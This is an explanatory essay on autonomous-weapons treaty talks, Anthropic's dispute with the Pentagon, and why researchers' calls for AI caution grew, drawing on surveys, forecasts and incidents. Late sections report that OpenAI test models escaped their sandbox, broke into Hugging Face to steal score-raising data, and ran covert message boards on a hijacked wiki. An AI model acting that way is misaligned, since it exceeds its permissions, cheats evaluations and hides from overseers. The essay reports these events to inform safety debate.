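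### Consensus in Geneva

In that 2023 joint call, Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president asked governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. They repeated the appeal in August 2026, warning that "the risks have intensified", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva that November. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a Stop Killer Robots count of 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. The convention has 128 members, but it decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal.

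In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) traces how the wording of the text changed over the week. He favours a treaty, but the changes themselves are clear enough.

| Time | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
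| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The majority made nearly all the concessions because it wanted an agreement and Russia didn't need one. If the talks collapsed, the existing law would stand, which Russia says it prefers. Each concession therefore weakened the text without obliging Russia to accept it. Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. The United States favoured voluntary norms and could also wait.

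Under the final decision, the expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the decision as a "significant step forward". The group's previous task was to formulate only elements of an instrument, so the new one goes slightly further. Guterres's deadline has passed, and Russia and the United States can each still block both the text and a decision on its legal status.

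Supporters could seek a treaty outside the CCW, for example through the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. ICRC (2024) reports that 164 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons there. Governments frustrated with the CCW wrote the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines outside it. But Russia and the United States never joined that treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers could limit exports and make the weapons less acceptable, but it would do much less to protect a country that expected to face them in battle.

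### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

No treaty or general US statute bans autonomous weapons, so a promise to use AI only lawfully does little to restrict them. The Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over such a promise. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the court's opinion, reports that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" clauses in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept such a clause, and Anthropic refused. In early March Hegseth declared the company's models a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered their removal within 180 days.

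Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Hegseth and Trump accused it of endangering American lives with ideological posturing, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Hegseth had blacklisted the company through two designations under different laws, and the courts split on them. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). She also blocked an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models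 shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

It was reasonable for Anthropic to refuse to sell its product for a purpose it thought dangerous, and for the Pentagon to refuse to buy from a supplier whose terms it disliked. If the dispute had ended there, the Pentagon could have gone to a competitor, and Anthropic's limit would have applied only to its own models. The fear that a model might fail in mid-operation is a good reason to keep it out of weapons, but it does little to justify Hegseth's order, which forbade contractors to use the same model for unrelated civilian work.

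The government's best argument is that voters can remove the officials who run the army but not the managers of an AI company. Google's staff did not consult voters either when they pushed their company out of Project Maven. But voters have little basis for judging those officials if the limit is whatever the law allows, the law mostly doesn't address these weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own directive. Congress could settle this by specifying which uses of autonomous weapons are lawful. Until it does, a supplier's refusal is one of the few limits on these weapons that the Pentagon does not control. Refusing is expensive, and Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

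On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In late November, Morse thought the court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, any other company weighing a refusal has one ruling that the punishment is illegal and another that it is reasonable.

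## Why calls for caution grew as systems became more capable

Few AI researchers in 2009 would have expected an AI company to fight the Pentagon in court over limits on its own product. The AAAI panel that year saw no need for urgent action. Selman, its co-chair, recalls that warnings came from outside the field and that panellists found them alarmist. About five years later, he reported that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. In 2023, many of the best-known people in AI signed a letter asking for a pause in training, a statement about the risk of human extinction, or both. By July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading developers wanted a way to slow development.

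There are four common explanations for the growing calls for caution: AI systems improved faster than experts had expected, more people used them and some were harmed, experts changed their minds about the danger, or publicity and commercial interest drew more attention to old worries. These explanations overlap, since experts presumably changed their minds because of something they saw or heard.

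### Progress that surprised researchers

Selman's main reason is that machine perception had begun to work, after more than 50 years of trying. Researchers had developed methods for planning, search and reasoning that assumed machines would have information about their surroundings, which they usually lacked. Selman says that even Stanley, the robot car that won a desert race in 2005, drove around "blind". Once programs could recognise objects and speech, researchers could put decades of older methods to use, so this one advance raised expectations for many kinds of system.

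Few people had predicted this progress. The core ideas behind neural networks, the programs that now do the recognising, dated from the mid-1980s, and many researchers had given up on them. The networks turned out to need several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. If a lack of hardware had held them back, progress could continue for as long as someone paid for more. Selman had not measured the change in his colleagues' mood, but he had co-chaired the sceptical panel and had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

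Much of the change dates from an image recognition contest in 2012, in which programs had five guesses to name the object in a photograph. A neural network from the University of Toronto was wrong 15% of the time, while the runner-up was wrong 26% of the time. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Many experts had thought such a win was about ten years away.

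In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, gave a reason to expect more such results. They trained language models of many sizes and found that the prediction error fell along a smooth curve, a "scaling law":

L(N) = (C / N)^0.076.

Here N is the number of parameters and C is a constant that they estimated from their measurements. L is the average error on each piece of text, equal to the natural logarithm of the model's perplexity. The formula holds as long as neither data nor computing power runs short. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies L by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84. If a model has an L of 2.5, a model ten times larger should have an L of about 2.1, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 8 instead of about 12.

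That May, OpenAI described GPT-3, which could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, an ability researchers call few-shot learning. Given some sums with their answers, the full 175-billion-parameter model got every two-digit addition right, while a 13-billion-parameter version got about half right. The formula for L does not predict that jump. A company could therefore be fairly confident that a larger model would be better, and raise money to build it, without knowing what the model would be able to do. This is a stronger reason for caution than a run of surprises alone, because it means someone will probably fund the model that produces the next surprise.

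### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

ChatGPT was free and anyone could use it, though it was not a large advance on models that OpenAI was already selling to programmers. The podcast *The Last Invention* notes that it reached a million users in five days, while Netflix took more than three years. The comparison favors ChatGPT, since Netflix began by mailing DVDs to paying customers.

Google's managers reacted quickly, declaring a "code red" in December 2022. Microsoft announced a further investment in OpenAI in January 2023 and added a chatbot to its search engine in February. Within days the chatbot told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, which did far better than its predecessor on many professional exams.

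The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter eight days later. It objected to laboratories racing to build systems that their own makers could not understand or reliably control. It called for a six-month pause that outsiders could verify, and for a government moratorium if the laboratories refused. During the pause, laboratories would write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Stuart Russell signed the letter, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

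In May Geoffrey Hinton, who had led the Toronto team in 2012, said he had left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of all three companies signed this time.

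The extinction statement makes the more alarming claim but doesn't call for any action, so the difference between the two lists of names is better evidence of what the signatories were willing to give up than of how worried they were. ChatGPT, which mostly changed who was paying attention, and GPT-4, which was a real jump in ability, both came out within four months of the letter, so the timing can't show whether ability or publicity mattered more.

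### Harms on the record

Some calls for caution responded to injuries that had already happened. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The safety driver was looking at her phone. Investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact. It kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something unknown, and with each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it never predicted her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

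Scoring systems did less visible harm. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined a program that rated defendants in Florida by their risk of reoffending. Among people who were not charged again within two years, the program had rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 24% of white defendants. The company that sold the program replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both claims can be true when the two groups reoffend at different overall rates. In August 2020 England's exam regulator used a formula that lowered almost 40% of the A-level grades teachers had proposed. The government dropped it within days, after students protested.

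None of these systems was especially capable. They did harm because people relied on them for more than they could do. This makes the second explanation partly independent of the first, and it is also why the resulting calls, for testing, audits and rights of appeal, differ so much from a call to stop training.

Wray cites Stanford's AI Index, which documented 233 AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. The index had counted 149 in 2023. It mostly counts incidents reported in the press, so the total grows when journalists take more interest. Use of AI grew faster than incidents did. OpenAI reported 300 million weekly ChatGPT users in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. These figures are good evidence that more people encounter AI failures, but they don't show that any one use has become more dangerous.

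### What surveys of researchers found

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an early survey of four groups of experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013, with 170 replies to 549 invitations. The median expert put an even chance on human-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050. On average, the experts saw about a one in three chance that it would turn out bad or extremely bad. The experts were not a random sample, since one of the four groups had attended conferences on human-level AI.

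The research group AI Impacts used a more systematic method. It wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published at two leading machine learning conferences, and in 2023 it expanded to six conferences and journals. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeats nearly all the earlier questions. High-level machine intelligence means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

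| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | 2061 | about 2060 | 2047 |
| Median chance of an "extremely bad" result, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Want society to give safety research more priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |

Researchers came to expect powerful AI sooner, and more of them wanted work on safety. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad result did not change, so the growing calls for caution were not due to the typical researcher thinking catastrophe more likely. Support for safety work had risen by 20 points by the summer 2022 survey, before ChatGPT was released, and rose by one point afterwards. The expected date of powerful AI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved about 13 years earlier over the next year.

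The exact numbers are unreliable because small changes in wording shift them a lot. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the date given for an even chance of machines taking over every task was 2047, but for every occupation it was 2116. One group of respondents gave a median of 5% for AI causing extinction or something similarly severe. Another gave 10% for the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI, even though the outcome can't be more likely from one cause than from all causes combined.

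Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the survey and the headlines that followed it. One worry is that frightened researchers are more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that the invitation did not mention risk, and that researchers who had thought little about the subject gave the same median of 5%. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it does less to address the suspicion that people write "5%" when they mean "small, but I can't rule it out".

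Who answers a question can matter even more than how it is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event, asked much the same extinction question before anyone had spoken, gave a median answer of about 50%.

More recent surveys suggest a further change. In 2023, about 35% of AI Impacts' respondents thought slower progress would be better for humanity, while 38% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, so the difference in results is only weak evidence of a change in opinion.

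### Publicity and money

Selman listed commercial interest "at a scale never seen before in our field" among the causes of faster progress. That interest may also have made the warnings more prominent. Calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and strict rules are easier for a rich company to follow than for a small one. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's Brain research team, argued in 2023 that some large companies were stoking fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. *Beyond the AI Hype*, by the European think tank CFG, finds both inflated valuations and real technical breakthroughs, so evidence of hype does not rule out real progress.

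The commercial explanation fits the extinction statement best, since the statement required no sacrifice from the companies. It fits other calls badly, because Wiener and Weizenbaum had no AI product to sell and Hinton gave up a job. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) is unlikely to win Anthropic customers, although the institute, as a campaign group, also gains from attention.

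Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes his reply to the charge of hype, "This is not a marketing stunt." He added that executives and senior researchers tone down in public the fears they express in private. He would be expected to deny the charge whether or not it was true, but giving up his job makes the denial more credible. Sincere people can still be wrong, and colleagues who talk mostly to one another may talk themselves into a panic. His post had 24.1 million views within days, an audience that Wiener's lecture never had.

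### The sceptics' case

In 2015 Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He thought nobody could do useful work on the faults of a machine so far off that its design was unknown, and that the worry distracted from problems such as lost jobs. Oren Etzioni, who had written about the first law of robotics with Weld in 1994, asked AAAI fellows in 2016 when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, 92.5% chose "more than 25 years" or "never". Russell and Allan Dafoe objected that a person can expect superintelligence in 30 years and still want to prepare for it.

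Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, explained in 2017 why people misjudge AI. When a person can describe a photograph, we rightly assume they can also answer questions about it, because people who can do one can usually do the other. But a machine's success at one task may not be evidence that it can do another. Brooks also warned that early improvement in an ability often levels off, and that companies take far longer to adopt a technology than its inventors expect.

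Bender, Gebru and their colleagues focused instead on harms that people were already suffering, which they described in a 2021 paper drafted some months before Gebru left Google. When the pause letter appeared, four of them replied that it focused on imagined future minds and ignored exploited workers, biased decisions and the concentration of power. In their view, the danger comes from companies rather than runaway machines, and talk of such machines helps companies avoid blame.

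Later results have made the argument that superintelligence is far off outdated. Selman's slides use a sentence from Etzioni as an example of an unsolved problem: "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." A program had to work out whether the ball or the table was made of Styrofoam. By 2020 GPT-3 got almost nine in ten such puzzles right. Superintelligence has not arrived, so the fellows' forecast has not strictly failed, but it is no longer reasonable to call superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon", as Etzioni did when he summed up the forecast. The idea that language models only recombine text without understanding it also matters much less in practice, because they now solve mathematical problems whose answers nobody had written down, whether or not that counts as understanding.

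Brooks's points have aged better. The abilities of AI systems remain uneven. Princeton CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a conversation between the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Melanie Mitchell, describes playing rock-paper-scissors with chatbots. The chatbot always loses because it moves first, but it explains the defeat by guessing that its opponent is good at reading robot minds. Newer models may well pass that test, but developers keep finding odd gaps of this kind. Adoption is also slow, with little visible effect so far on overall output or employment.

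Sceptics have also made bad forecasts. Luu, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, checks the record of Zitron, a widely read critic of the industry who described Meta as "kind of a dying company" in November 2024. Meta's revenue rose by 22% the next year. Higgins (2026), another sceptic, says in *Hyster-AI* that fears of AI escaping human control "aren't based in actual reality", though he grants that AI improving itself is concerning on the face of it.

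The critics were right that present harms are real, and the incident counts support this. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that fears about the future draw attention away from those harms, in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Participants who saw headlines about catastrophic risk worried more about catastrophe but no less about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments did not measure effects on legislators' time or research money, which are more limited than people's capacity for worry.

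### Forecasts, escapes and polls in 2025 and 2026

If surprise at AI's abilities drives concern, we would expect recent forecasts to have been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts from the previous 18 months or so with what happened. Some of those forecasts come from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which surveys experts and the public every month.

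| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task a model completes 80% of the time, by the hours a person would need | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
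| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | Median AI researcher in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not yet | Not yet |

Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, were the furthest off. AI researchers' forecasts were closer but still too slow, and company leaders' forecasts were slightly too fast. Todd chose which forecasts to score and has built his career around persuading people to take such risks seriously, but he lists his own misses.

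Bolder predictions have often come true late or not at all. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the speed in their own very aggressive scenario, which they later raised to about 75%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts only one success among five settled predictions, most of them from famous people in AI, but five high-profile predictions are a poor sample. These results are compatible with Todd's, because a forecast can overestimate the speed of progress and still be more accurate than the median forecast.

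People who work on the models report the same surprise. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years at Google measuring what models can do, called the recent pace "a shock". *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Its 1,171 signatories from frontier companies include Kaplan and Amodei, who both worked on the scaling law. The statement does not ask for an immediate slowdown, and signing it required little of them.

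Much of the new concern is about recursive self-improvement. I. J. Good published the argument in 1965, but Conitzer (2026) says in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that the idea was abstract and futuristic until AI became good enough at programming, mathematics and long research tasks to make it plausible. He also argues that nobody yet has a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes.

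The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 gave people something more definite to worry about. According to Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit flawed software, in an environment it considered highly isolated. The models could reach one internal service, used for downloading approved programs. They found a previously unknown flaw in it, broke into other OpenAI systems and got onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, broke into its systems and took information that raised their scores. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*, adds that unauthorised message boards were central to the breach.

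GPT-2 could not have done this, which supports the explanation that greater ability was the cause. But carelessness also mattered. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit systems in nuclear plants, told Booth that an environment connected to a download service was never truly sealed. She recommends ordinary engineering measures, such as physically disconnecting a dangerous test from the internet. Others called for live monitoring and broader reporting requirements. The California and New York laws require a report only if an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI could lawfully have stayed silent. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, objects to describing such agents as rebels because the word hides the practical issues. That objection is fair, but the description doesn't change the damage agents do when they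 break into a company to cheat on a test.

The calls became more extreme in September. Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon's resignation led other researchers to speak out. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano knows the methods well, so his opinion deserves more weight than a celebrity's. It is still one person's judgement about an unprecedented event, and the researchers' surveys show that such judgements vary widely.

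The public was worried before these events. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. A week after Coxon resigned, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two thirds saw a moderate risk. The questions differed, so the two figures can't show how much the warnings changed opinion.

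In a poll of 2,140 adults later that month, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted the same for protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Most people evidently share both the future worry about control and the present one about workers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI's development but not stop it.

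### Separating ability from publicity

Advances in capability and publicity usually come together, because a striking new model also makes headlines, but at least once they did not. According to Horvitz and Selman, some members of the 2009 panel thought the public already felt a sense of urgency, partly because of a book and a forthcoming film about the "singularity", a supposed moment when machines escape human control. The experts were exposed to the same publicity, but it didn't persuade them, and many changed their minds only after computer vision began to work. The rise in support for safety research between 2016 and mid-2022 also suggests that capability mattered more than publicity, although many articles about AlphaGo and GPT-3 appeared in those years too.

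Better evidence would require asking the same people the same question at short, regular intervals. If researchers' concern rises after a model does something new in private tests, before the press hears of it, the cause is more likely to be the model's ability, whereas a rise after a viral post with no new results is more likely to come from publicity. An experiment could also show test results to some researchers and alarming headlines to others, then compare their answers. Questionnaires before and after a talk, like those at Harvard, isolate the effect of persuasion quite well because the models don't change during the talk, but an audience that starts at 50% is a poor guide to other people. A long pause in progress would also help, because concern based on ability should then begin to fade.

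Undisclosed incidents may offer the best test. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related escapes had "been happening for a while" inside the company before July. Moody reports that OpenAI also seems to have known for months that its agents had taken over an old German wiki as a message board and imitated its administrator's name with a Cyrillic letter. The agents' abilities made these events possible, but the public could not react to either until somebody disclosed it, so disclosure determined when outsiders began to call for limits. If companies had to report every escape promptly, with its date, researchers could check whether staff concern rises when the escape happens and public concern rises when the report appears.
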